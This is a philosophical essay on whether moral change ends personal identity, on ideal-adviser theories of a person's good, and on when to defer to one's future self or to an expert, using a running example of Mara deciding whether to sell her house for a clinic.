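De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues reply in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity* by reversing the story. If Bob starts out cruel and becomes kind, he changes just as much, but people tend to say he is still the same person. De Freitas and colleagues think this is because people believe Bob was good in essence all along. They also report that participants' belief in a good essence statistically explains their judgments of identity, whereas their judgments of similarity don't.

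De Freitas and colleagues think that people often mean it seriously when they say someone is no longer the same person. In 1848 an iron rod went through Phineas Gage's skull, and he changed from a mild-mannered, responsible young man into an impulsive, foul-tempered one. His family said he was "no longer Gage". According to De Freitas and colleagues, his family felt that the person they loved was no longer there. A changed person still keeps his passport and his debts because these belong to his legal identity, which follows his body and its history.

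Starmans and Bloom replied in a letter titled "If You Become Evil, Do You Die?", and they think the answer is plainly no. They accept that becoming bad seems a bigger change than becoming good, and that this is because people believe in a good true self. But kindness could be the most important thing about Bob without being necessary for him to exist. Similarly, a town may care about its hospital mainly for the emergency ward, but the hospital can stay open without it. Starmans and Bloom compare the remark about Gage to "I'm just not myself today", which nobody takes literally.

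They add that legal identity partly depends on what people think about personal identity. If surgeons moved Fred's brain into the body of a man who had died, we would give that body a new name and a new legal identity. Nobody suggests giving someone a new name and legal identity when they become immoral.

The two sides disagree about what participants mean by "the same person", so it helps to ask a less ambiguous question. In *One but not the same*, Schwenkler and colleagues asked participants to count people. They analysed answers from 268 participants who had read about a man called Phineas becoming either cruel or kind after an accident. Participants first rated on a seven-point scale whether Phineas had survived, or had died and been replaced by someone else, with lower scores favouring survival. They leaned towards survival in both cases, but less so when he had become cruel (3.3, against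 2.7 when he had become kind). They then said how many people the story was about, leaving out the doctors and two commentators. About 92 per cent said one in the cruel version, and about 93 per cent in the kind version.

Schwenkler and colleagues also repeated the experiment about Jim and included 171 participants in their final analysis. The first two rows of the table show average ratings of the statement that he is still Jim, where higher numbers mean more disagreement.

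| | Jim unchanged | Jim without memories | Jim without a conscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still Jim? (Strohminger and Nichols) | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Still Jim? (*One but not the same*) | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Participants who counted one person (*One but not the same*) | 86% | 91% | 93% |

People were less willing to call the man without a conscience "still Jim" than the unchanged man, but no more inclined to count a second man. (In the repeated experiment, the difference between losing memories and losing a conscience was not statistically significant.)

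A later series of four experiments, with 2,446 participants, makes it less likely that participants were judging only by the body. The researchers used objects to illustrate the two meanings of "same" and then asked which meaning applied to people who had changed. They concluded that the earlier answers had been about similarity. When another person's brain or soul had entirely replaced someone's own, most participants said that the individual had changed, even though the body hadn't. A substantial minority disagreed, so some people may well judge by the body.

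Another group of researchers asked people about moral change using Lithuanian's separate phrases for the two kinds of sameness. Participants regarded someone who had changed morally as a very different sort of person but the same individual.

### Debts and duties

We can also ask people what should happen after such a change. If Jim no longer exists, the man who wakes up shouldn't have to repay Jim's loans, and Jim's family may not owe that man what they owed Jim.

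In *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?*, Protzko, Tobia and colleagues (2023) told 289 Americans about a fundamentally good person who borrows 10,000 dollars, gets a speeding ticket on the way home from the bank, and later has an operation. Afterwards, the patient has either forgotten how to swim or lost all moral conscience. Participants thought that losing a conscience changed who someone was much more than forgetting how to swim did. Yet 87 per cent said that the patient still had to repay the loan and 92 per cent that the patient still had to pay the fine, with no detectable difference between the two kinds of loss. More than a third of the participants had failed a comprehension check, but including them doesn't seem to have affected the result.

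The simplest explanation is that people use "a different person" to mean someone whose features have changed. Protzko and colleagues mention this reading, and the work they cite for it includes a later paper by Strohminger and Nichols themselves. The other explanation they consider is that people think the individual has changed but that debts stay with the body. They tested this with a story in which surgeons swap the brains of two women, Jane and Anne, after Jane has run up a $2,000 debt. Of the 257 participants who thought somebody should still pay, half charged the whole debt to the woman with Jane's body, 21 per cent charged it all to the woman with Jane's brain, and the rest divided it between the two. So people's opinions about debts aren't a straightforward guide to their opinions about identity either.

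To study duties to loved ones, Everett and colleagues asked 290 Americans to imagine that a mad scientist had swapped the brain of someone close to them with a stranger's. In different versions of the story, both patients were otherwise unchanged, had lost their memories, or had lost their consciences. When asked which patient was their loved one, 18 per cent of participants answered "neither" if nothing else had changed, 32 per cent if the patients had lost their memories and 40 per cent if they had lost their consciences. Both patients then fell ill, and there was only enough medicine for one. In the same three versions, 7, 5 and 23 per cent of participants would save neither.

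Everett and colleagues take this as evidence that people are thinking at least partly about identity. They argue that if the judgments were only about similarity, people shouldn't think their duties had changed. But there are other reasons to refuse the medicine. In the story, the patients feel nothing when the scientist threatens to torture people they used to love. Someone might think such a patient is dangerous, or no longer deserves her help, without doubting who he is. People often think they owe less to a friend who has betrayed them, even though they still consider him the same person.

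The second experiment, with 288 participants, gave less support to the idea. Participants now had to decide which patient, if either, to take home and care for. Ratings of whether the patient was still their loved one didn't differ significantly between the three versions. Participants felt less duty to care for a patient who had lost either memories or conscience, with no significant difference between the two losses. Everett and colleagues say they don't know why the earlier effect on identity didn't appear.

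### From losing values to sharing them

These experiments investigate what people think about identity, and a majority can be wrong. Their answers would matter more if social conventions helped determine identity, but we would still have to consider everything people say and do. Most participants said there was only one Jim, and most of those asked about the loan expected repayment from the borrower, whether or not the borrower had a conscience.

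The answers are better evidence about what people value in each other than about whether someone is still the same person. The Russian's wife may be right that she has lost the man she loved, if she loved him for his generosity and he has none left. She can grieve over that loss, or leave him, without believing that he has ceased to exist.

The answers also don't suggest that an agent who shares a person's values is that person. In these stories one person changes, and participants say whether he is still the same person. Even if they were right that Jim could not survive without his conscience, it would follow only that having it is necessary for being Jim, not that it is sufficient.

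Findings by Heiphetz and colleagues make the inference from shared values to identity look even weaker. Participants thought the moral beliefs most important to who someone is were those that nearly everyone holds. Mara thinks murder is wrong, but so do her friend, the builder and almost everyone else in the valley, so that belief can't be what distinguishes her from them. Her more unusual concerns distinguish her more, but participants thought that changing a controversial belief or a personal preference would make less difference to who a person was.

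## Whether a better-informed version of you has authority over you

Mara doesn't know whether the clinic's site floods. We can imagine a version of her who does, who also knows what every life open to Mara would be like, and who never makes a mistake in reasoning. Philosophers call this version an ideal adviser. She seems to have a better claim to authority over Mara than the friend or the inorganic being, because she appears to be Mara without the ignorance. On some theories, the adviser's wishes determine what is good for Mara rather than just indicating it.

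### Railton's construction

The simplest theory of this kind equates what is good for a person with what she wants. It fails because people often want things out of ignorance. Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants to drink what is in his glass because he thinks it is gin, when it is petrol. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, a 1995 paper on such theories, describes someone who wants to see a man hanged but loses the desire on learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. The change looks like an improvement, and information seems to be responsible for it.

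We could instead equate Mara's good with what she would want for herself if she were fully informed. But informed people have different needs. A LessWrong post co-written by crazy88 describes someone who wants to see a film. She has good reason to look up when it starts, but her fully informed self already knows and has no wish to look. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving theorems. That self's desire to work on a hard problem has little bearing on what would be a good life for the labourer.

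Peter Railton proposed a solution in 1986. Call the actual person A.

1. Give A full and vivid information about herself and her circumstances, and remove all her mistakes in reasoning. The result is A+.
2. Ask A+ to consider A's situation, with A's limitations.
3. Ask what A+ would want A to want or pursue there, which may differ from what A+ wants for herself.
4. Whatever A+ would want for A is what is good for A.

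The labourer's A+ may love theorems and still want the labourer to take up gardening. Railton requires A+ to be perfect only at "instrumental" reasoning, which means working out how to achieve her ends, and he doesn't require her to be kind.

### Advice and example

Michael Smith used a case adapted from Gary Watson to explain the difference between following A+'s advice and following her example. A squash player has just lost badly and is so angry that she wants to hit her opponent in the face with her racquet. A perfectly rational version of her would walk over and shake the opponent's hand. If the actual player tried that, she would lose control and hit her opponent. So her rational self would advise her to leave the court and calm down.

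The same difference arises when someone needs information. With Mara's earlier utilities, keeping the house is worth 6, and selling it is worth 5 if she thinks the clinic has an even chance of surviving. Suppose a cheap survey would tell her for certain whether the clinic would survive. She could then sell the house if it would and keep the house if it wouldn't, which is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8. A+ would never pay for a survey because she already knows about the river, so Mara would do badly to imitate her by not buying one.

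Shemmer argues that even if A+ knows the site is dry, she shouldn't simply want Mara to sell, because Mara would have to acquire a desire that nothing she knows supports. He thinks A+ should want Mara to adopt a desire only if Mara could rationally adopt it on learning that A+ wanted her to. In his view, the advice becomes an imposition unless it has a justification that Mara, or someone she has good reason to trust, could in principle understand.

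A+ also needs to know which of Mara's desires to accept and which to correct. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, argues that A+ can ignore a desire that rests on a mistake about means, such as Mara's wish for the site by the river if the site isn't dry. But A+ has to take as given Mara's abilities and her basic desires, the ones that don't depend on any others.

Tubert uses this to answer Robert Johnson's objection that the adviser model connects a person's reasons to somebody's advice but not to anyone's motivation, since neither A nor A+ has to want to do what A+ recommends. Tubert replies that A already has the motivation, because A+ has to base her advice on A's own basic desires. The squash player may not feel like leaving the court, but something she already cares about could move her to leave.

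### Whether A+ is too different from A

Giving Mara full information would change more than what she knows. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the appeal of a bird's-eye view that would include every point of view Mara would have if she led each of her possible lives. Norlin (1995), reviewing the paper, explains why Rosati thinks Mara might not care what A+, who has this view, wanted for her. To understand how much it upsets people when a friend points out their faults, A+ must be able to empathise with them. If Mara had no empathy, the wishes of an empathetic A+ might not matter to her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her who loves chocolate wants her to.

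According to Shemmer, Rosati allows that such a person could say that A+ is "not really her". Rosati thinks we can give authority to the informed point of view as long as it addresses the concerns that made us look for it, and she doesn't insist that A+ be the same person as A in the ordinary sense. Mara looks for a better-informed view because she cares about the valley and her home. If full information destroyed A+'s interest in both, A+ would fail this condition even if she were undoubtedly Mara. Rosati also worries that so many changes might give A+ character traits we would find repugnant.

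Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's motives include her ideals about what kind of person to be. Mara might lack empathy but wish she had more of it. An empathetic A+ would then be closer than Mara is to the person she wants to be. This reply works only if Mara has that ideal, and someone content to be callous could still ignore A+.

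Sarch (2010) instead rejects Rosati's starting point, that something can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it. He considers five arguments Rosati gives for it and concludes that none succeeds. If he is right, A+ could be correct about what is good for Mara even if she could never care about it, though that wouldn't give her a motive to listen to A+.

Norlin suggests giving A+ only the information A can take in. This would keep A+ closer to A, and he thinks Rosati might accept it. But A+ would no longer know everything relevant, so an expert might sometimes know better than A+ what would be good for A.

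### Too many voices

Rosati also doubts that a fully informed adviser is possible. Suppose someone must choose between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of determined insensitivity. To appreciate either life fully, she would have to be the sort of person who could live it. As Norlin explains the argument, an adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine.

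David Sobel raised four related objections in 1994, which crazy88's post summarises. The first is that there are too many voices, because a person's outlook changes over time and the outlook of her fully informed self will change with it. The A+ based on Mara today might want her to build the clinic, while the A+ based on Mara in thirty years might want her to keep the house. Choosing one of them seems arbitrary, and combining their views requires some way to weigh one against the other.

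Two more of Sobel's objections concern how A+ could learn what every life is like. If she lived them one after another, each would affect her experience of the next. She could instead forget each life before starting another and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like living it, and the process might drive her mad. Sobel's last objection is that A+ might compare A's life with her own and decide that A would be better off dead. We might judge life after a severe brain injury this way, because we notice how much the person has lost and overlook what is still good in her life.

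The post discusses these objections because of Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 suggestion that a very powerful AI should be guided by humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. A commenter on the post illustrates the basic idea with a woman who mistakes a glass of bleach for water. A machine would model how she makes decisions, separate what she wants from what she believes, replace her beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and then bring her water. The commenter adds that real people's wants are too messy for the general problem to be this simple.

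To answer Sobel, the post considers a parliament in which the machine would simulate versions of a person that had developed from different starting times and along different paths, and let them vote and trade with each other. This would combine their views without anyone having to live every life and forget it. But no member could compare all the possible lives from experience, and if most of those lives led to madness, a randomly chosen parliament would be mostly mad. The post also leaves open whether members would still think the actual person better off dead. It argues that some imperfection is acceptable because the parliament would only estimate what someone values. A theory that *defines* a person's good, as Railton's does, has to give the right answer in every case.

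### Why idealise at all?

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asks why, if a person's desires determine what is good for her, we should correct them first. Sobel discusses this question in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009). Enoch compares correcting desires with putting a new battery in a watch. A new battery makes sense because the watch is supposed to show the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, the reading could never be wrong and the watch would never need a new battery. In the same way, Enoch thinks correcting desires makes sense only if some things are good for us whatever we want.

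Enoch concludes that theories like Railton's face a dilemma. If they rely on actual desires, they give absurd results in cases like the glass of petrol. If they rely on corrected desires, the correction has no good justification unless they give up the idea that desires come first. He allows that a theory is easier to defend if it is presented openly as a revision of our ordinary idea of value.

Sobel replies that the information is meant to show people what their options are really like. To find out which flavour of ice cream Mara likes best, we might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order. These steps help ensure that she responds to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste she used beforehand. We don't need to know in advance which flavour is the right answer, and no flavour has to be best independently of her tastes.

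This is a good reply when information leaves Mara's tastes unchanged. If tasting thousands of flavours made her a connoisseur, the test would measure what a connoisseur likes, and she could ask why that should matter to her. Railton would have the connoisseur choose for the untrained Mara, but then we need to know what standard the connoisseur should use when choosing for someone else.

### Choosing which self to consult

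Even if full information is possible and worth having, it may lead to more than one A+. Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, imagines someone called Greenie who wants health, happiness and close relationships, and cares intensely about the environment. With full information and consistent values, she might become a marine biologist, a climate scientist, an investor in green technology or even an eco-terrorist. Each would be an ideal version of Greenie, and some would be horrified by the others.

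We could give authority to the ideal self most like Greenie as she is now. Horne objects that we idealise because people's present outlooks are often mistaken, so an ideal self doesn't gain authority by being close to Greenie's present outlook. Alternatively, the ideal selves could vote. But the calculation might be far beyond what Greenie could follow, and the voters might support the winning option for contradictory reasons, so she could reasonably be unmoved by the result.

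Horne's solution is for Greenie to do what her chosen ideal self would want, meaning the one she would pick if she could see them all. That self acts like a trustee, looking after her interests without simply obeying her. Horne defends letting the ignorant, muddled Greenie choose on the grounds that idealising has already removed the options that depend on ignorance and muddle, and only her own preference is left to decide between the rest. People already reason a little like this when they turn down a powerful job because they don't want to become the person who could succeed in it.

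In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith suggests that anyone with full information would be more like a god than an improved human being. He imagines a version of himself, "galaxy Joe", with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. He can't explain to Carlsmith what is good about it, but he insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that created galaxy Joe, but he can still wonder whether that process would enlighten or corrupt him.

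In a more ordinary example from Carlsmith, a novel with no falsehoods or logical errors regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read it may think it brainwashes people, but if she reads it, she will think it opened her eyes. The facts alone don't seem to settle whether her fully informed self should have read it. She could rely on her present views about which influences to trust, but those may conflict or be mistaken. To ask what her ideal self would say, she must already know which self is ideal. Her approval after reading it isn't enough, because successful brainwashing can also leave people approving of what was done to them.

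Carlsmith concludes that your ideal self has authority over you only if you choose to give it some, and that in making such choices you partly create the self you consult. A friend of his feared that his own ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could simply reject that self's values. You can still be wrong about how to get what you want, and you can reasonably trust a self that sees more than you do. If nearly all of Mara's plausible ideal selves thought that selling the house would be a disaster, she would have good reason to keep it. But she would be treating them as advisers, and Carlsmith says he could choose to defer to advisers who aren't versions of him.

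### Replacing A+ with a stranger

Suppose a stranger knows everything A+ knows, including Mara's values, what she enjoys and what she can do. He reasons as well as A+ and cares about Mara as much. Both know that the river will never reach the clinic, so selling is worth 10 to Mara and keeping the house is worth 6. Both will advise her to sell. Mara gains nothing by consulting A+ instead of the stranger, so the quality of the advice doesn't depend on who A+ is.

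Even advice from A+ may be bad if A+ has no concern for Mara. Shemmer describes a man, John, who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. John's wish reflects his own goals and doesn't show what is good for the neighbour. Similarly, if A+ wants a life of leisure for herself and one of hard work for A, we shouldn't conclude that hard work is good for A. Shemmer argues that Railton's theory relies on A+ having goodwill towards A, which full information doesn't guarantee. In one of his examples, a gay man's fully informed self has become a homophobe, is disgusted by him and wants him to start changing his desires.

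| Adviser | Has full information | Has goodwill towards Mara | Can Mara rely on the advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ as Railton hopes she will be | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The stranger | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An A+ who despises Mara | Yes | No | No |
| Mara as she is now | No | Yes | Not about the river |

We can't repair Railton's theory just by requiring A+ to be benevolent. Shemmer points out that benevolence means wanting to promote someone's well-being, and well-being is what the theory is supposed to explain. This circularity matters less to Mara, who wants advice about her house rather than a definition of well-being.

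A defender of A+ could reply that identity explains why A+ would care about Mara. If A+ expected to lose her extra knowledge tonight and wake up as Mara tomorrow, ordinary concern for her own future would lead her to give good advice, whereas the stranger would need some other motive. This gives us a reason to expect goodwill from A+, but no further reason to prefer A+ once we know that the stranger has goodwill too.

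The defender could also say that some knowledge is available only to A+. Perhaps nobody else can know exactly how vanilla ice cream would taste to Mara, so no stranger could have the same knowledge. But the duplicate from the copying machine has Mara's palate and could taste it for her, so the adviser would only need to be like Mara. Shemmer doubts that even A+ could justify recommending vanilla to someone who has only ever tried chocolate, unless vanilla served some purpose that person already had. He counts this against the theory, since vanilla might well be good for that person.

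A more serious reply is that the test misses the point of Railton's theory. As Sobel explains, desires of the right kind are supposed to *make* things good for a person, whereas a good adviser only needs to recognise what is good. If the stranger loved mountains, that wouldn't make a house in the mountains good for Mara, because only her own informed desires could do that. The stranger could find out what A+ would want for Mara and tell her, but A+'s wishes would still be what made his advice correct.

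This does give A+ a special role. Her desires matter because they develop out of Mara's, and perhaps not because she is numerically identical with Mara. Carlsmith suspects that galaxy Joe might not be him, but doesn't think this would matter, because some form of psychological continuity might be enough. If we fully informed the duplicate instead of Mara, she would probably want the same things for the valley, though we would have to make sure she was thinking about Mara's home and not her own.

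Mara can't consult A+, so she can only estimate what A+ would want. Her ignorance about the river limits how accurate her estimate can be. The friend who has studied the river records and knows Mara well may make a better estimate than Mara can.

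## Deferring to an agent whose values are exactly yours

Mara shares her values with the friend who has studied the river records, with herself tomorrow morning, and with a version of herself whom someone drugged overnight. All three would want the same things for the valley and the house, so she can't use their values to decide which of them to believe about the river. If being the same person as Mara gives anyone a special claim to her deference, it should give one to her future self, who will usually know more than she does now.

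### Deferring to your future self

Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection in "Belief and the Will" (1984), on which rational people defer to their own future beliefs. It concerns conditional probability, which is the probability someone gives to one claim on the supposition that another is true. If P(H) is Mara's present probability for a claim H, and Q(H) is the probability she will have later, Reflection requires that

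P(H | Q(H) = r) = r

So on the supposition that she will be 90 per cent confident tomorrow that the site is dry, she should be 90 per cent confident of it now. Her present probability should therefore be an average of the ones she might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she thinks tonight's survey report will leave her either 90 or 50 per cent confident, with equal probability, she should be 70 per cent confident now.

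The best-known argument for Reflection is that a bookmaker could take money from anyone who violates it. Suppose Mara thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that tomorrow she will be 90 per cent confident that the site is dry. But she also thinks that if she does become that confident, the site will have only a 60 per cent chance of being dry. The bookmaker offers her trades in a ticket that pays £100 if the site is dry.

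1. Today Mara agrees to sell him the ticket for £60 if she turns out to be 90 per cent confident tomorrow.
2. She also bets him £15 at even odds that she will be that confident.
3. If she is, she will pay £90 tomorrow to buy the ticket back. She loses £30 on the ticket and wins £15 on the bet.
4. If she isn't, the ticket never changes hands and she loses the £15 bet.

Mara loses £15 either way, although she thought each trade was fair when she made it. Philosophers call a set of trades like this a Dutch book.

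Now suppose Mara expects someone to slip a drug into her coffee tonight that will make her 90 per cent confident that the site is dry, whatever the evidence. The drug won't change her values or turn her into somebody else. But her confidence tomorrow gives her no reason to be confident now. The bookmaker could still make money from her, because she will pay too much for tickets once she is drugged, but that doesn't make her present beliefs unreasonable.

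Christensen (1991), in *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs*, compared a person's present and future beliefs with those of a husband and wife. Suppose a couple share their savings, and he is 60 per cent confident that the site is dry and she is 90 per cent confident. A bookmaker can buy a ticket that pays £100 if the site is dry from him for £60 and sell it to her for £90, so the couple is sure to lose £30. They would be wise to talk before either bets again. But nobody thinks rationality requires spouses to have the same beliefs, so the fact that a bookmaker can exploit their disagreement doesn't show that either is irrational.

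In the case of the drug, Mara could remove the conflict between her present and future beliefs only by adopting a belief now that she has no evidence for. This counts against the objection that the conflict is a kind of inconsistency because Mara, unlike the couple, is one person.

Philosophers are reluctant to reject Dutch book arguments altogether because a similar one supports conditionalization, the rule that after learning something, a person's new probabilities should equal her old ones on the supposition that it was true. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs explains why counterexamples to Reflection therefore seem to threaten conditionalization too. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues that we can keep the argument for conditionalization without the one for Reflection, which relies on dubious assumptions of infallibility. Without those assumptions, someone who violates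 Reflection but follows conditionalization isn't open to a sure loss, while someone who updates by a different rule still is.

Van Fraassen (1995) compared most of his critics' examples to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgment when he heard the sirens. He then generalised his account of opinion and defended it without Dutch books. We could exclude such cases by limiting Reflection to future selves who are thinking clearly. If Mara is certain that before tomorrow she will learn only truths, forget nothing and update by conditionalization, and that she will know her own probabilities, Reflection follows from the ordinary rules of probability. But she then has to judge whether tomorrow's Mara will be well informed and sober before deferring to her, as she would with anyone else.

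*A Non-factualist defense of the Reflection principle* (2013) reports a general consensus that Reflection, understood as a principle about whose opinions have authority, doesn't apply to people who fall short of ideal rationality. The paper accepts this but argues that Reflection was never meant to be about reasons for belief. If so, Reflection doesn't support the idea that Mara should believe something because her future self will.

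### What is special about your own future beliefs

Brian Hedden takes the comparison with other people further in *Reasons without Persons* (2015). He argues that what it is rational for someone to believe at a given time depends only on her state of mind at that time, and not on facts about personal identity. On his view, her beliefs about her own past and future opinions should play the same role in her reasoning as her beliefs about anyone else's.

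The copying machine makes this plausible. Suppose Mara is about to step in, and she knows that one of the two women who wake up will read the river records and become 90 per cent confident that the site is dry. To decide how much weight to give that opinion now, Mara would want to know how carefully the woman will read, but she wouldn't need to know which box the woman will wake in. People who disagree about whether the duplicate is Mara should still be able to agree on how strongly the duplicate's opinion supports the claim that the site is dry.

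A common worry is that Hedden's view permits too much. If someone was sure on Monday that the site was dry and sure on Tuesday that it flooded, but learned nothing in between, she seems irrational in a way that two people who disagree need not be. Hedden can reply that a body of evidence supports only one degree of confidence, so on at least one day the evidence didn't support hers. Anyone who thinks the same evidence can reasonably support different opinions needs another explanation of why she seems irrational.

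Even if Hedden is right, Mara's future self will usually be a better guide than an equally clever stranger, because she inherits Mara's evidence. Suppose an old farmer has told Mara about a flood that is missing from the records. If the friend is 90 per cent confident that the site is dry but hasn't heard the farmer's story, Mara should probably be less confident than that, whereas if tomorrow's Mara is 90 per cent confident, she will already have taken the story into account. This advantage depends on memory, so the duplicate would have it too, and Mara may lose it if she has forgotten the farmer in thirty years' time.

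The two cases also differ in practice, because Mara can choose whether to let her friend decide anything, but she has to leave tomorrow's decisions to tomorrow's Mara. That gives her a reason to write down what the farmer said and to stay away from the coffee, but not a reason to believe now whatever she will believe later.

### Total trust

Even when an expert is sober and well informed, Reflection makes it impossible to defer to her if she is unsure that her opinion is the best informed one. *Deference done better* calls such an expert "modest". Suppose the friend's opinion about the river is the best informed one, but she is only 70 per cent sure that it is. If Mara supposes that the best informed opinion is exactly the friend's, then she must be certain whose opinion is best informed, while the friend is not. So Mara can't adopt all of the friend's opinions, as Reflection requires.

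A popular alternative is to adopt the opinions the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert, but this allows Mara to defer to someone who is reliably wrong. Suppose that if the site is dry, the expert is 80 per cent confident that it floods, and if it floods, she is 80 per cent confident that it is dry. Mara could work out the truth if she learned exactly what the expert thought, and so could the expert if she learned that these were the expert's opinions. The two would then agree, as the principle requires. But Mara would lose every time if she let the expert bet for her on whether the site was dry.

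*Deference done better* recommends total trust instead. Mara totally trusts her friend if, whenever she learns that the friend expects a quantity to be at least t, she expects it to be at least t herself, for every quantity and every t. If we write M for Mara's expectation and F for her friend's, this means that

M(X | F(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t

Like expected utility, an expectation is a probability-weighted average. X could be the number of days a year the site is under water, or how much an option is worth to Mara. If the friend's estimate is high, Mara's must be high too, but the two estimates can differ.

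According to the paper's main theorem, when Mara and her friend share payoffs, she will let the friend make any decision for her, expecting to do at least as well as if she chose for herself, if and only if she totally trusts the friend. Sharing payoffs means that the friend chooses whatever is best according to Mara's utilities and the friend's own probabilities. The theorem therefore doesn't cover experts with different values, who might use their knowledge to get things Mara doesn't want.

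A choice between two options, A and B, shows why total trust is enough. The friend chooses A when she expects it to be worth at least as much as B. Total trust means that Mara would expect this too if she learned that the friend did. So whenever the friend would choose differently from Mara, Mara should expect to be no worse off with the friend's choice. The proof for more than two options is longer.

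No weaker condition is enough. Suppose that when the friend expects a project to be worth 10 or more, Mara expects it to be worth only 7. If the choice is between the project and a guaranteed amount slightly below 10, the friend will choose the project in those cases, though Mara thinks it is worth only 7. If the guaranteed amount is close enough to 10, Mara will do better by taking it herself than by letting her friend decide.

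### A worked example

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the theorem with an example that has two possible states, which we can take to be that the site is dry and that it floods. Mara thinks they are equally likely. The friend will be 80 per cent confident that the site is dry if it is, and 90 per cent confident that it floods if it does. Someone must bet on one of the two states, and the bet pays 1 if correct and −1 if not.

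| | Friend's expectation from betting on "dry" | Friend's expectation from betting on "floods" | Friend's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The site is dry** | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 | Dry | 1 |
| **The site floods** | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | Floods | 1 |

If Mara chooses for herself, she can expect 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 from either bet. If she lets her friend choose, she gets 1 in either state, so delegating is worth 1 to her.

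The same expert would help Mara with the house, which is worth selling only if the clinic has more than a 60 per cent chance of surviving. If the clinic survives exactly when the site is dry, the expert will sell the house if the site is dry and keep it otherwise. That is worth as much to Mara as a survey that established whether the site is dry.

Mara totally trusts this friend without copying her opinions. If Mara learned that the friend was 80 per cent confident that the site was dry, she should be certain that it was, because the friend would be only 10 per cent confident if it were not. So Mara may sometimes do better by hearing her friend's opinion than by delegating to her. Suppose someone offers a bet that pays 1 if the site is dry and loses 9 if it floods. The friend would always decline it, since even when the site is dry, her expected payoff is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1. Mara would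 also decline it given what she knows now. But if she first learned what the friend thought, she could accept the bet when the site was dry and decline it otherwise, for an expected payoff of ½ × 1 = 0.5.

*Deference done better* also gives the conditions an expert must meet to deserve total trust. When there are only two possibilities, the friend must be at least as confident that the site is dry when it is dry as when it floods, and Mara's own probability that it is dry must lie between those two levels of confidence. Here the friend is 80 per cent confident when the site is dry and 10 per cent confident when it floods, and Mara is at 50 per cent, so both conditions hold. If Mara were 95 per cent confident that the site was dry, she would expect to gain 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 from the last bet. The friend would still decline it, so Mara would rather choose for herself.

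When there are more than two possibilities, trusting an expert about every yes-or-no question isn't enough. Dorst had earlier conjectured that it would be, as long as the trust extended to conditional questions such as "If the site floods at all, does it flood every year?" Dorst and his coauthors then found a counterexample. In the version below, a bet pays 29 if the site never floods, −3 if it floods occasionally and −13 if it floods every year. Declining the bet pays 0.

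| | Never | Occasionally | Every year | Expected payoff of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara's probabilities | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |
| The expert's, if it never floods | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.9 |
| The expert's, if it floods occasionally | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| The expert's, if it floods every year | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

Whenever Mara learns that this expert gives an answer at least a certain probability, she should give it at least that probability too. But the expert will accept the bet whatever the river is like, and Mara expects to lose from it. Total trust rules out such an expert because it applies to every quantity, including the bet's payoff.

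*Deference done better* also proves that you totally trust someone about a quantity if and only if you expect her estimate of it to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable if everyone expects their own estimate to score better than any other particular number. The result depends on allowing many such measures. If you measured accuracy only by the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between a probability and the truth, you could expect someone to be more accurate than you and still not want her to make your decisions.

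Herrmann and colleagues think people rarely meet the conditions for total trust in practice, because total trust covers every quantity and hence every decision. Mara needs much less. If the outcome depends only on the river, it is enough for her to totally trust the friend about the river, even if she wouldn't let the friend choose a pension for her.

### Believing an expert and following a recommendation

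The friend in these examples always uses Mara's utilities, but a hydrologist who only reports a probability doesn't have to use anyone's. If she tells Mara that the clinic has a 70 per cent chance of surviving, Mara can see that this is above her own threshold of 60 per cent and sell the house. Suppose, though, that the hydrologist is more cautious and would sell only if the chance were above 77 per cent. If Mara asks her what to do, she will sincerely recommend keeping the house. Mara would be wrong to follow that advice, even though she would be right to believe the hydrologist's estimate.

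Bennett (2022), in *Judging Expert Trustworthiness*, distinguishes epistemic trust from recommendation trust. Epistemic trust is believing something because the trusted person says it is so. Recommendation trust is believing that you should do something because that person says you should. He adapts a case from medical ethics in which a woman has breast cancer that shows no sign of having spread. Her doctor recommends surgery, radiation therapy and chemotherapy, and warns her that the chemotherapy will cause months of great discomfort. She has recently divorced and gone back to work, and she may reasonably suspect that the doctor has underestimated how much her job matters to her. She could then reject the recommendation while still accepting everything the doctor has told her about the disease and the possible treatments.

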